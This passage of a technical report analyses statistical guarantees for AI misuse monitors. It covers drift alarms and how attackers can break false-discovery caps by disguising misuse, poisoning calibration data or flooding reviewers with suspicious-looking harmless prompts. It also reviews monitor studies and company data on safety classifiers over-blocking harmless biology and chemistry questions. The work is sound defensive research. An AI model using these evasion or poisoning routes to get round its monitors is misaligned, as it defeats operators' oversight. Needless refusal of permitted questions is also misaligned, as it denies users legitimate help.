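The updates mattered more than any other part of the method. When Opoku and Banahene compared methods with equally strict thresholds, PromptShift-CRC was never more than about half a percentage point better than the simple rule with updates. An existing method that combines several step sizes did as well or better in most settings. One reason PromptShift-CRC gained so little is that similarity measures mostly group prompts by topic, which is a weak guide to risk. In the toxicity test, when a prompt came from the most toxic quarter, the weighting gave other prompts from that quarter only 1.03 times the weight of the rest.

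The researchers also checked whether unfamiliar prompts were a warning sign. The least familiar prompts had slightly more violations than the others in a test with exam questions, but fewer in the toxicity tests. An operator therefore cannot rely on this measure of drift to show when a threshold has stopped working.

### What a drift alarm can do

Some alarms do limit the chance of a false alarm. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) builds on conformal test martingales, which work like the bets behind e-values. The operator starts with an imaginary $1 and repeatedly bets on the next p-value. If the data are still exchangeable, the p-values are evenly spread and no betting strategy makes money on average. An alarm set to go off when the stake reaches $100 then has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely.

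Their version uses weighted p-values to adapt to mild covariate shifts instead of raising an alarm. In their example of a model that predicts sepsis, a somewhat younger group of patients should cause no alarm, but a new microbe especially dangerous to children should. A second bet, on the inputs alone, helps explain the alarms that do occur. If the main alarm sounds while the inputs look unchanged, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably shifted.

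The 1% limit applies only to false alarms, so the method can still miss a shift or detect it late. Prinster and colleagues bet on whether p-values are generally low or high. In the security course example, even the best fixed bet of this type would need about three million exchanges to turn $1 into $100. At a million exchanges a day, that would take about three days, and the monitor would raise about 3,000 false flags in that time.

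Betting only on the very lowest p-values would raise an alarm much faster, but misuse would also trigger it. Without labels, a new attack can't be distinguished from a new harmless use that looks like one. For a monitor with human reviewers, the review queue may be the better alarm. A jump from about 90 flags a day to 1,200 would be obvious, and a few dozen reviews would show that most of the new flags were false.

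An alarm cannot correct the flags already raised or make the old calibration set valid again. The operator has to collect fresh traffic and recalibrate, and the new set will be valid only until benign traffic changes again.

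## What can hostile users do to the guarantee?

Users can also change traffic deliberately. Attackers disguise misuse so that the monitor misses it, and some people may try to get harmless exchanges flagged, for instance to waste reviewers' time. The first tactic lowers the share of misuse that the monitor catches. The second can break the cap on false flags, because in the outlier set-up that cap depends on strong assumptions about benign cases and none about what misuse looks like.

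| What the attacker changes | Assumption broken | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, by disguising it | None | More missed misuse |
| Misuse, by sending blatant cases in bulk | None | Higher false-positive rate, with the FDR still within its cap |
| Misuse, by fitting it to the benign scores in the batch | Misuse does not react to benign scores | FDR above its cap, by a limited amount |
| Benign traffic, by sending harmless messages that look like misuse | New benign cases are exchangeable with old ones | FDR above its cap |
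| Calibration set, by adding high-scoring misuse | All calibration cases are benign | More missed misuse |
| Calibration set, by adding many low-scoring cases | Calibration cases resemble new benign traffic | FDR above its cap |
| Reviewers' labels, by getting suspicious-looking benign cases labelled as misuse | Labels are correct | FDR above its cap |

### Attacks that change only the misuse

Suppose attackers in the running example disguise their requests so well that the monitor catches 16 of the 100 misuse cases instead of 80. With a fixed threshold that produces nine false flags, the false-flag share rises from 10% to 36%, although nothing has changed for benign users. With BH, the cap still holds, but an operator with 125,000 calibration cases needs at least 80 exchanges that outscore all of them, so BH will almost always flag nothing.

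The false-flag share at the fixed threshold would also reach 36% if attackers gave up on 80 of the 100 misuse attempts and the monitor caught 16 of the other 20. That would be a success, with four missed cases instead of 84. An operator therefore can't tell from a rising false-flag share alone whether attackers are evading the monitor or giving up.

An attacker could also send 920 blatant misuse cases, which the monitor catches along with the usual 80. A 10% cap on the FDR then allows about 111 false flags instead of nine. The FDR is no higher than before, but an innocent user's risk of being flagged can be about 12 times as high. If one cap covers several categories of misuse, the blatant cases could be spam while the extra false flags fall on security researchers.

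The attackers considered so far don't know the benign scores in the batch. Su (2018), in *The FDR-Linking Theorem*, analyzes attackers who know them all. Such an attacker adds just enough blatant misuse to bring a benign case within BH's limit. With ten new cases and a 20% cap, the limits rise in steps of 0.02. If the lowest benign p-value is 0.03 and the others are high, one blatant misuse case is enough. The benign case is then second in order, with a limit of 0.04, so BH flags it and one of the two flags is wrong.

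Su proves that even this attacker cannot push the FDR above

α × (1 + ln(1/α))

if the benign p-values are positively dependent, as conformal p-values are. For a 10% cap, the limit is 33%, however large the batch. To guarantee 10% against such an attacker, the operator would have to run BH at 2.05%. In the running example, that raises the number of calibration cases needed to flag the 80 misuse cases by themselves from 125,000 to about 610,000.

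Su also considers an attacker who knows every benign p-value except the lowest. If the benign p-values are independent, the FDR under this attack is below 3.5 × α. This limit is tighter than the first only when α is below about 8%.

### How a few altered cases enlarge the set of flags

An attacker who can change benign p-values can do more damage. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg* (Chen, Szechtman and Seri, 2025) studies an attacker who sees every p-value before BH runs, knows the cap and which cases are benign, and can alter up to c of the p-values. The main attack lowers the p-values of c benign cases that started with high ones. BH flags these cases, and because its limits grow with the number of flags, it may also flag others.

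In the earlier ten-case example, BH flagged four cases. Suppose the three highest p-values belong to benign cases. Lowering one of them to 0.01 produces five flags. Lowering all three to 0.01 produces eight, because the case with a p-value of 0.15 is now flagged too. It moves from fifth place to eighth, which raises its limit from 0.10 to 0.16.

For independent p-values, Chen and colleagues prove that

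new FDR = old FDR + expected value of (c ÷ new number of flags)

as long as there are at least c benign p-values above the cap to alter. (The attack leaves other batches alone, and they add nothing.) The second term is the altered cases' own share of the flags. The unaltered benign cases contribute the same amount as before on average, because a looser threshold lets in more of them but also increases the number of flags by which we divide.

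The damage therefore depends on how many flags there are. If BH would otherwise flag nothing, one altered case can make the false-flag share 100%. Among 100 flags, it adds about one percentage point. Chen and colleagues simulated batches of 1,000 cases, 100 of them real effects (here, misuse), with a 10% cap. The columns show how far the average misuse score was above the average benign score, in standard deviations:

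| Altered cases | FDR, no difference | FDR, 1 standard deviation | FDR, 2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 75% | 14% |
| 10 | 99% | 84% | 36% |
| 100 | 99% | 91% | 72% |

Chen and colleagues point out that BH's guarantee contributes to this weakness, because when scores barely separate misuse from benign cases, BH stays within its cap by rarely flagging anything.

They also tested the attack on credit card transactions, using conformal p-values from about 142,000 genuine transactions. Each batch had 900 genuine transactions and 100 frauds. With a 10% cap, altering one case barely changed the FDR, but altering five raised it to 17%, altering ten raised it to 23%, and altering 20 raised it to 31%. With 20 altered, BH raised 89 flags on average, so the formula predicts an increase of about 22 percentage points, which matches the result.

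A typical batch in the running example has a similar number of flags, 88, of which eight are false. Altering ten benign exchanges in a million would raise the false-flag share from 9% to about 18%.

Days without misuse are safer than the simulations suggest, because a conformal p-value can't be lower than about 1 in 125,000. On such a day, about eight benign exchanges score higher than every case in the calibration set, and an attacker would have to alter about 72 more before BH flagged anything. With a calibration set of ten million cases, the size BH needs to flag a single misuse case, altering one exchange would be enough.

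Few attackers could know as much as the theorem assumes. Chen and colleagues note that an attacker who can't tell which cases are benign could choose at random among the high p-values, and would do nearly as well when most cases are benign. But this attacker still sees and edits the whole batch, whereas a user of an AI service controls only their own messages. A more realistic attacker is a user who sends harmless messages that look like misuse. This user doesn't need to know anyone else's p-values, and each of these messages that the monitor flags adds a false flag in the same way.

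### Poisoned calibration data

If an operator refreshes the calibration set from live traffic, users can influence it. Misuse that reviewers mistake for benign use makes the monitor less likely to flag misuse, and in the running example a single such case could disable it. If that case scores higher than the 80 misuse cases in the new batch, their p-values double to 2 in 125,000. BH then can't flag any of them unless it flags at least 160 cases, up from 80, so it almost always flags nothing.

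*Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (2026) proves that contaminated calibration data can make prediction intervals infinitely long once the contaminated share reaches the permitted error rate. For a monitor with a required false-positive rate of 1 in 112,000, the equivalent share is one contaminated case in 112,000.

Attackers can also push the threshold the other way. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026) describes both directions for systems that collect calibration scores from many participants, some of whom lie. Adding low scores to a monitor's calibration set makes ordinary benign cases look unusual by comparison. A formula from Bashari and colleagues, in their work on contaminated calibration data, shows by how much. If every added case scores below the threshold,

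limit on false-positive rate = target × (1 + added cases ÷ (original cases + 1))

Doubling the limit would therefore take about 125,000 added cases, compared with the single high-scoring case that could stop all flags.

An attacker who wants false flags needs far fewer wrong labels if they fall at the top of the ranking. Suppose reviewers label the eight highest-scoring benign cases as misuse and so drop them from the calibration set. About 72 new benign exchanges, instead of eight, would then outscore every case left in the set, and around half of BH's flags would be wrong. An attacker might cause these labeling errors by reporting harmless but suspicious-looking exchanges as misuse, if reviewers tend to believe such reports.

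Reviewers' labels also affect the online rules that learn from them. Under OnlineSCI, for example, each time a user persuades a reviewer to clear a real attack, the threshold rises and later attacks become harder to catch.

### When users can see the flags

A user who sees a block knows which message triggered it and can reword the request. When attackers do this, a cap on the miss rate may fail, but the cap on false flags in the outlier set-up still holds. Attackers can do more damage if they have access to the detector's scores. Li (2026) tested network intrusion detectors in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* and found that attackers with this access could reduce coverage by up to 19 percentage points. Coverage is the share of cases whose set of possible labels contains the true one.

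Harmless users adapt too. A chemist who rewords a question to avoid another block probably lowers its score, which makes false flags rarer and leaves the cap valid. People who send harmless prompts to find out what gets blocked make false flags more common and can invalidate the cap, because their prompts look more suspicious than the calibration cases.

Some statisticians model such reactions as a game. In *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024), people know the test and decide whether to take part based on what they expect to gain, as a company might before a drug trial. The paper proves an upper bound on a version of the FDR under this behaviour. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) designs tests for people who have different private information. The decision to take part is more like an attacker's choice between trying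 and giving up than like rewording a message until it passes. Rewording is the more pressing problem for a monitor that lets users see which messages it blocks.

### What the defences assume

Checking the labels of the highest-scoring calibration cases already saves reviewers' time, and it is also the defence that takes the least work. It would catch the single case that stops all flags, if reviewers recognise it. Removing those cases without checking them would help the attacker by raising the false-positive rate, as it did in the image tests by Bashari and colleagues. Neither method removes low-scoring padding.

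Operators can also check the p-values. In *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*, Araz and Spannowsky (2026) treat an uneven spread of p-values among known benign cases as evidence that the calibration set is no longer comparable. On public particle-physics data, calibrating on neighbouring measurements made ordinary background look like a signal of about 46 standard deviations.

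An audit like this would expose a large failure, but it needs trusted benign cases that resemble live traffic. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 112,000, even 112,000 such cases would produce about one false flag, which is too few to tell a doubled rate from chance.

Limiting how much each account can contribute helps most against attacks that need many cases. If the operator counts each account once, both in the calibration set and in the new batch, padding the calibration set with 125,000 cases takes 125,000 accounts. Adding ten false flags takes only ten accounts, and adding a single mislabelled misuse case takes one. The defence therefore depends on how hard it is to open accounts, and it works best alongside label checks.

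Worst-case bounds require a limit on what the attacker can change. The formula from Chen and colleagues is not such a bound, because their attack isn't always the best one. With one altered case and a difference of one standard deviation, the best attack raised the FDR to 77.5% instead of 75.1%. However, Su's argument still applies to the unaltered benign cases, and the altered ones can add at most c false flags. Together, these facts give

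FDR ≤ α × (1 + ln(1/α)) + expected value of (c ÷ number of flags)

For a 10% cap, ten altered cases and 98 flags, the bound is about 43%, compared with the 18% that the simple attack achieves.

Other work provides bounds for poisoned data. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) covers changes to the features or labels of calibration cases, and *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) also covers poisoned training data. Both protect coverage, not the FDR. *On the Robustness of Bandit Multiple Testing* (Zhou and Liu, 2026) controls the FDR in a setting where the tester chooses which hypothesis to sample next and an attacker corrupts at most a fixed fraction of the data. For a misuse monitor, that fraction would have to be tiny, since one bad calibration case in 125,000 can stop the monitor from flagging anything. The total variation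 bound also covers hostile changes, but it is just as demanding.

Li tested two further defences. Calibrating on manipulated traffic restores the coverage guarantee only if the operator knows how attackers will manipulate the traffic and can generate examples. Restricting the detector to features that attackers can't influence blocked all 180 attempted attacks, but lowered the detector's accuracy by 7 to 14 percentage points. A misuse monitor would probably lose more accuracy, because most of its input is text that the user wrote or prompted.

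## How have these methods performed on language-model monitors?

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 calibrate a language-model monitor on past cases and then measure its errors on new ones. All four limit the false-positive rate, but none limits the false discovery rate across users.

Bista and colleagues screened emails for phishing. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, 2026) checked outputs as a model wrote them. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (*E-valuator*, 2026) tried to spot AI agents heading for a wrong answer. Gao tested probes that read a model's internal states.

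| Study | What counts as a benign case | What the guarantee limits |
|---|---|---|
| Bista and colleagues | A legitimate email | FPR per email, averaged over calibration sets |
| Schirmer and colleagues | A correct or harmless output | FPR per output, either on average or with a chosen confidence |
| Sadhuka and colleagues | An agent's run that ends in a correct answer | FPR per run, with a chosen confidence |
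| Gao | A request or task without the event the probe predicts | FPR per request or task, with 95% confidence |

Other researchers have applied BH and e-BH to language models for purposes other than flagging users. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) runs a version of BH on several scores for the same prompt, and its guarantee also limits the false-positive rate rather than the FDR. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) uses e-BH to cap the FDR, but among discovered model behaviours rather than flagged users.

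### Email screening and the cost of coarse scores

Bista and colleagues collected 39,935 public emails and scored them with three models. They trained BERT on part of the collection and asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o for the probability that an email was phishing. To target a false-positive rate of 1%, they flagged new emails whose conformal p-values, calculated from 2,000 legitimate emails, were at most 0.01.

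The table compares this with ordinary tuned thresholds on 7,991 new emails. "Phishing" includes spam, which made up 71% of the unwanted emails.

| Scorer | Distinct scores | Tuned: FPR | Tuned: phishing caught | Conformal: FPR | Conformal: phishing caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

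All three conformal thresholds met the 1% target, but GPT-4o's missed 44% of the phishing emails because of ties between scores. One of GPT-4o's ten possible thresholds flagged 0.1% of legitimate emails and the next one down flagged 1.5%, so the operator had to use the stricter one and leave most of the 1% allowance unused. Raising the target from 0.1% to 1% made no difference for GPT-4o, and neither did raising it from 1% to 5% for Claude. Rescaling the scores doesn't help because tied scores stay tied.

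Bista and colleagues tried two ways of breaking the ties. Averaging three runs of GPT-4o, with randomness in its answers turned on, gave 105 distinct scores and caught 73% of the phishing at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, but tripled the cost. Breaking ties at random caught 80% at a false-positive rate of about 1.1%, but two random draws gave different results for 7% of emails.

Coarse scores are common in other models too. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) examined 25 combinations of model and dataset. A model's stated confidence gave between 1 and 13 usable thresholds, with a median of 6. Asking for three decimals made the ranking of cases worse in all six combinations tested. Combining ten queries raised the median to 228 thresholds, though it sometimes made strong models rank cases worse.

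Newer models also concentrate their confidence scores on a few values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its answers.

An operator could instead read the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible next words, which give a finer score, but many companies don't expose them. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, notes that Claude has never returned them and that Gemini stopped doing so with version 3.1 Pro. Hsiao got models to spread their stated confidence more evenly by changing the prompt to warn them that they had been overconfident and ask them to argue both sides before answering. Newer models lost little accuracy. However, a misuse monitor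 needs fine distinctions among the very highest scores, which an even spread across the whole scale does not guarantee.

In the running example, tied top scores could prevent BH from flagging anything. Suppose the monitor gives its highest score to all 100 misuse cases and to one benign exchange in 10,000. The lowest possible p-value is then about 1 in 10,000, so BH with a 10% cap can't flag any exchanges unless it flags about 1,000 or more. Only about 200 exchanges have the top score, so BH flags nothing, and a larger calibration set would not change that.

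### From a false-positive rate to a false-flag share

Bista and colleagues also estimated that if 2% of emails were phishing, BERT, their best scorer, would have a precision of 0.776. About 22% of its flags would be wrong, despite a false-positive rate of 0.6%. It would raise 58 false flags per 10,000 emails, compared with 83 for the tuned threshold. If phishing were as rare as misuse in the running example, at one case in 10,000, about 98% of the flags would be wrong.

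They did not try BH, but their figures suggest it would have worked with 2% of emails being phishing. At a p-value cutoff of 0.001, BERT caught 96.8% of phishing emails and flagged about 0.1% of legitimate ones. A batch of 10,000 emails with 200 phishing attempts would therefore produce about 194 correct flags and ten false ones. With the FDR capped at 10%, BH's p-value limit for 204 flags is about 0.002, so BH would flag all of these emails. The FDR would be at most 10%, and BERT would still catch about 97% of the phishing. The 2,000 calibration emails are enough because phishing is 200 times as common here as misuse is in the running example.

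All of these results used calibration and test emails from the same mix of sources. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from one public archive and tested it on those from another, the false-positive rate was 2.1%, about twice the target. GPT-4o's rate was 1.7% on a different pairing, while Claude's stayed below 1% in both directions.

The detection rates may also be too high. A simple classifier identified an email's source archive with 97.7% accuracy, so the scorers may have learned to recognise archives in addition to phishing.

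### One threshold for a whole output

Schirmer and colleagues treat each output as one case, represented by its most suspicious step, so that false alarms don't add up over the steps. After each step, a separate verifier model estimates how likely the output is to be safe, and the monitor raises an alarm as soon as this estimate falls below a fixed threshold.

The simpler of two ways to set the threshold is to apply the conformal p-value rule to each output's worst step, which limits the false-positive rate on average over calibration sets. The stricter way requires an upper confidence bound on the false-positive rate to be at or below the target. The limit then holds for the calibration set in use with, say, 95% confidence, but the monitor catches less.

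Schirmer and colleagues tested both on three kinds of data:

- **MATH**, a set of maths problems. The monitor looked for wrong solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and by the much weaker Mistral-7B, which solved 26%.
- **FineHarm**, a set of single exchanges, some with harmful replies. The verifier was a small model trained on the same dataset to detect harm word by word.
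- **Anthropic's red-teaming data**, in which people tried to get harmful replies from a model over several turns. Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier, scored the conversation after each turn.

The false-positive rate stayed within its target on all three datasets. The detection rate depended heavily on the verifier. The monitor caught nearly all the harmful outputs on FineHarm but fewer than 80% on the red-teaming data, where the verifier had not been trained for the task.

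On MATH, Schirmer and colleagues also replaced the verifier with the probabilities that Mistral-7B had assigned to its own words, which take less compute to obtain. At a target of about 30%, the monitor then caught around half of the wrong solutions, compared with over 90% with the verifier.

Calibrating on unsafe outputs to cap the miss rate also worked on MATH, but a low cap led to many false alarms. The targets were loose for misuse monitoring. Even the strictest false-positive target in the maths tests, 5%, would allow about 50,000 false flags in the running example.

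### A sequential test for agents

Sadhuka and colleagues use the whole history of scores instead of only the worst one. Their method, e-valuator, follows an agent through steps such as searches and calculations, with a verifier scoring the run after each step. It tracks the ratio

how common the scores so far are among failed runs ÷ how common they are among successful runs

and raises an alarm if the ratio gets too high. With a 5% target, the alarm level would be 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20. Suppose the first score is four times as common among failed runs as among successful ones, which makes the ratio 4. If the second score, given the first, is three times as common, the ratio rises to 12. A third score that is twice as common takes it to 24 and triggers the alarm.

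For a successful run, this ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a series of fair bets, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the run lasts. Among all bets of this kind, this ratio has the fastest-growing average logarithm on failed runs.

This argument requires the exact ratio, which nobody knows. Sadhuka and colleagues estimate it by training a classifier for each step on labelled runs. If the estimates are wrong, the bet may favour the alarm, and the estimated ratio can reach 20 in more than 5% of successful runs. Schirmer and colleagues found that e-valuator's false-alarm rate with the 1/α alarm level exceeded its targets of 5% and 10% on Mistral-7B's maths solutions. In the tests by Sadhuka and colleagues, a variant that relaxes the alarm level at the last step exceeded its targets on four of six datasets.

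To fix this, they set the alarm level from data. They hold back half of the calibration runs and record the highest ratio that each successful run reaches. They then choose a level so that, with a chosen confidence, no more than the target share of successful runs will exceed it. This works for any running score, so a badly estimated ratio can reduce detection but no longer breaks the guarantee.

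The results for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, show the trade-off at a 40% target:

| Method | Successful runs flagged | Failed runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Flag when the verifier's stated chance of success falls below 40% | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, with the variant of the 1/α level | 41% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, with a level set from data | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier's score, with a level set from data | 12% | 36% |

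The last row is far below its 40% limit. This may be partly because the verifier, Claude Haiku 3.5, stated a probability in words, which gives coarse scores. The ratio combines several scores, so it takes more distinct values.

Sadhuka and colleagues found that the ratio caught more failed runs than a calibrated threshold on the verifier's score, and usually caught them sooner. But Schirmer and colleagues found that a single threshold was about as good overall and raised alarms earlier. The two studies used different verifiers and measured speed differently. Schirmer and colleagues counted only the outputs that the monitor correctly flagged. A simple threshold may be enough when each score is already informative.

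Sadhuka and colleagues also explain why accurate probabilities do not limit the false-positive rate. Suppose a verifier gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the rest a 50% chance, and is right about both groups. Flagging every run with a chance of 1% or less would wrongly flag about half of all successful runs. Yet only 0.5% of the flags would be wrong, because successful runs are rare. Misuse monitoring has the opposite problem, where the false-positive rate is low but most flags are wrong.

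### Good rankings with few detections

Researchers often summarise a monitor by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Gao compared this with what monitors detect at a threshold fixed in advance, chosen to keep the false-positive rate within 5% or 10% with 95% confidence. The monitors in the table combine a probe with information from the visible text:

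| Task | AUROC | Benign calibration cases | 5% target: FPR / detected | 10% target: FPR / detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot high-stakes requests | 0.957 | 69 | 0.7% / 64% | 2.3% / 74% |
| Predict whether a model will refuse | 0.935 | 372 | 2.4% / 72% | 9.1% / 78% |
| Predict whether an agent will carry out injected instructions | 0.799 | 100 | 0% / 3% | 20.0% / 58% |
| Predict whether a web agent will fail | 0.871 | 23 | No threshold | No threshold |

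A monitor can have a high AUROC and still detect little, because AUROC averages over all thresholds while an operator uses only the strictest few. One probe in the injection test had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts, but at the 5% threshold it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the injected instructions.

Improving one measure can even worsen the other. When Gao retrained the refusal monitor to focus on low false-positive rates, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% target rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. (The same approach failed at the 5% target.)

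At the 5% target, adding a probe to the text-based monitor still raised detection from 38% to 64% for high-stakes requests and from 61% to 72% for refusals.

### Why 59 benign cases are the minimum

The web-agent monitor has no threshold because it had too few calibration cases. The strictest threshold that the data can support is the highest benign calibration score. This threshold is too low if none of the m calibration cases falls in the top α of benign scores, which has a probability of (1 − α)^m for independent cases. To keep that probability within δ, the operator needs

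m ≥ log δ ÷ log(1 − α)

For a 5% target with 95% confidence, α and δ are both 0.05 and the formula gives 58.4, so the operator needs at least 59 cases. A 10% target at the same confidence requires at least 29. The web-agent test had 23 cases, so Gao's rule raised no alarms, and Gao rightly does not count the resulting false-positive rate of zero as a success. Sadhuka and colleagues derive the same minimum for e-valuator.

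The weaker guarantee, which holds on average over calibration sets, needs only 19 cases for a 5% target, so 23 would have been enough. In the running example, where the target is 1 in 112,000, the formula for 95% confidence requires about 336,000 cases. These cases must also be independent, so ten attempts at the same task count as one case.

Gao handles ties by raising an alarm only when a score is strictly above the threshold. This keeps the guarantee valid for coarse scores, although the monitor may miss positive cases that score exactly at the threshold.

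Having enough calibration cases does not guarantee the target false-positive rate if later cases differ from them. The injection test used 100 benign calibration cases and a 10% target, but on new tasks the probe alone falsely flagged 14 of 75 benign cases (18.7%) and the combined monitor flagged 15 (20.0%). These counts are small, but Gao calculates that the probe would have had only a 0.2% chance of raising 14 or more false alarms if the calibration and test cases had been comparable. The likely cause is that the new tasks differed from the calibration tasks, even though both came from the same benchmark.

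### How far the tests are from real misuse

The four studies agree that calibration can keep false alarms within a target when new cases resemble old ones, but that detection depends on the score. A 10% cap in the running example requires a ratio of catch rate to false-positive rate of about 90,000. The table shows what some of the monitors achieved, and what share of their flags would be wrong if the cases they look for were as rare as misuse in the running example:

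| Monitor | Target FPR | Catch rate ÷ FPR | False-flag share at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT on emails | 0.1% | About 1,000 | About 91% |
| BERT on emails | 1% | About 170 | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 on emails | 1% | About 110 | 99% |
| Probe and text on high-stakes requests | 5% | About 100 | 99% |
| Probe and text on refusals | 5% | About 30 | 99.7% |

Some of these monitors might do better at stricter thresholds, but the tests were too small to show whether they would. Bista and colleagues had 3,911 legitimate test emails, so even if a monitor had flagged none of them, the test could only have shown, with 95% confidence, that its false-positive rate was below about 1 in 1,300.

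## What do companies report about false flags, and could they offer a guarantee?

Researchers can measure a monitor's error rates on test data because someone has already labelled every case. A company with live traffic has few such labels, so it is easier to publish how often the monitor flags anything. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has released several figures since 2025:

| Date | Published figure | What it measures |
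|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 0.38% rise in refusals | Extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations |
| January 2026 | 0.05% flag rate | Flagged queries as a share of all queries, harmful or not |
| June 2026 | Under 5% of sessions | Sessions in which a safeguard triggered |
| August 2026 | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Change in the number of flags, right or wrong |
| September 2026 | Lowest false-positive rates in three categories | A ranking without numbers |

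None of these is a false-flag share. Each figure could be accurate whether most of the flags were right or most were wrong.

### From 0.38% to 0.05%

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes monitors trained on examples that a language model writes from a list of rules about allowed and forbidden content. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, Claude's refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with these monitors, or about 19 extra refusals. The increase was not statistically significant.

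Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested a successor in a shadow deployment on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The classifiers scored live exchanges without acting on them, and would have refused 0.05% of all queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the figure in *Constitutional Classifiers++* includes harmful ones.

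Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. But Cunningham and colleagues also report a production refusal rate of 0.073% for their own version of the older design, and measured from that rate, the drop would be about a third. Two intermediate designs refused even less, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but testers found serious weaknesses in them more often. These comparisons are rough because the systems guarded different Claude models.

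In the running example, a 0.05% flag rate gives 500 flags. Only 100 exchanges are misuse, so at least 400 of the flags, or 80%, are wrong even if the monitor catches everything. In general,

false-flag share ≥ 1 − (misuse as a share of traffic ÷ flag rate)

All 500 flags could be correct if one exchange in 2,000 were misuse, but at least 499 would be wrong if only one in a million were.

The flag rate limits how high the false-positive rate can be, because false flags cannot outnumber flags. At most about one harmless query in 2,000 would have been refused, which is useful for an ordinary user to know. In the running example, capping the FDR at 10% would require a false-positive rate about 56 times lower than that limit.

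### What the Fable figures count

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its most capable model with extra safeguards. When a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (copying a model's abilities into another model), the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), these safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

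An outsider's test from the same month, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, shows how unevenly those fallbacks could fall. It put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5 through a coding tool, where a flag produced an error message. The classifiers blocked 43 of them:

| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
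| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The overall rate of 36% depends on the choice of subjects, but a biology student would have learned more from this table than from the figure for all sessions. The test measures the false-positive rate on harmless questions. It can't show what share of flags are false in real traffic, because the test included no misuse, so every flag was false.

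Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, expecting many false positives. It then rewrote the classifier's rules, retrained it, and found about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its own tests.

That reduction is consistent with very different changes in the false-flag share. Suppose 50 of 1,000 fallbacks were on real misuse before the update, and there were 150 fallbacks after it. If those 150 still included all 50 correct flags, the false-flag share fell from 95% to 67%. If correct flags also fell by 85%, the share stayed at 95%.

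Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) repeats the 85% biology figure for Fable 5.1 and also reports roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. The biology figure probably doesn't reflect a second improvement, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 states that the biological safeguards are the same as Fable 5's.

The September ranking comes from a billing rule in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. Customers pay for some requests that a classifier stops before the model answers, but only in biology, distillation and frontier language model development. Anthropic says its false-positive rates are lowest in these categories. The share of flags that are false could still be highest there if misuse is much rarer in these categories than in the others.

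Newer announcements describe safeguards in more general terms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) calls Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards "strong". OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding unnecessary refusals, but this seems to describe the model's own behaviour rather than flags from a separate monitor.

### Who decides that a flag was wrong?

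The share of flags that are false depends on how the company defines a violation. Anthropic deliberately blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely benign. In its August announcement, it counts flags in this margin as false positives, but the system card defines false positives as uses "the classifier is not intended to block", which could exclude these flags.

Suppose a monitor flags 100 requests, of which ten are clearly harmful, 20 have both harmful and beneficial uses, 60 fall in the safety margin and ten are requests the company never meant to block. The false-flag share is 10% if the policy includes the margin, 70% if it doesn't, and 90% if only clearly harmful requests count as misuse. A company could therefore meet a cap on this share by widening its policy while flagging the same requests. A guarantee is meaningful only if the company fixes its policy before anyone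 labels the cases.

A person or a model then has to apply the policy. Anthropic used a language model to decide which sessions in one cybersecurity test were purely defensive. A model grader is much cheaper than human review, but it may make the same mistakes as the classifier. If half of all flags are wrong and the grader accepts 40% of the wrong ones as correct, the measured false-flag share will be only 30%. A grader that labels real attacks as harmless raises the measured share.

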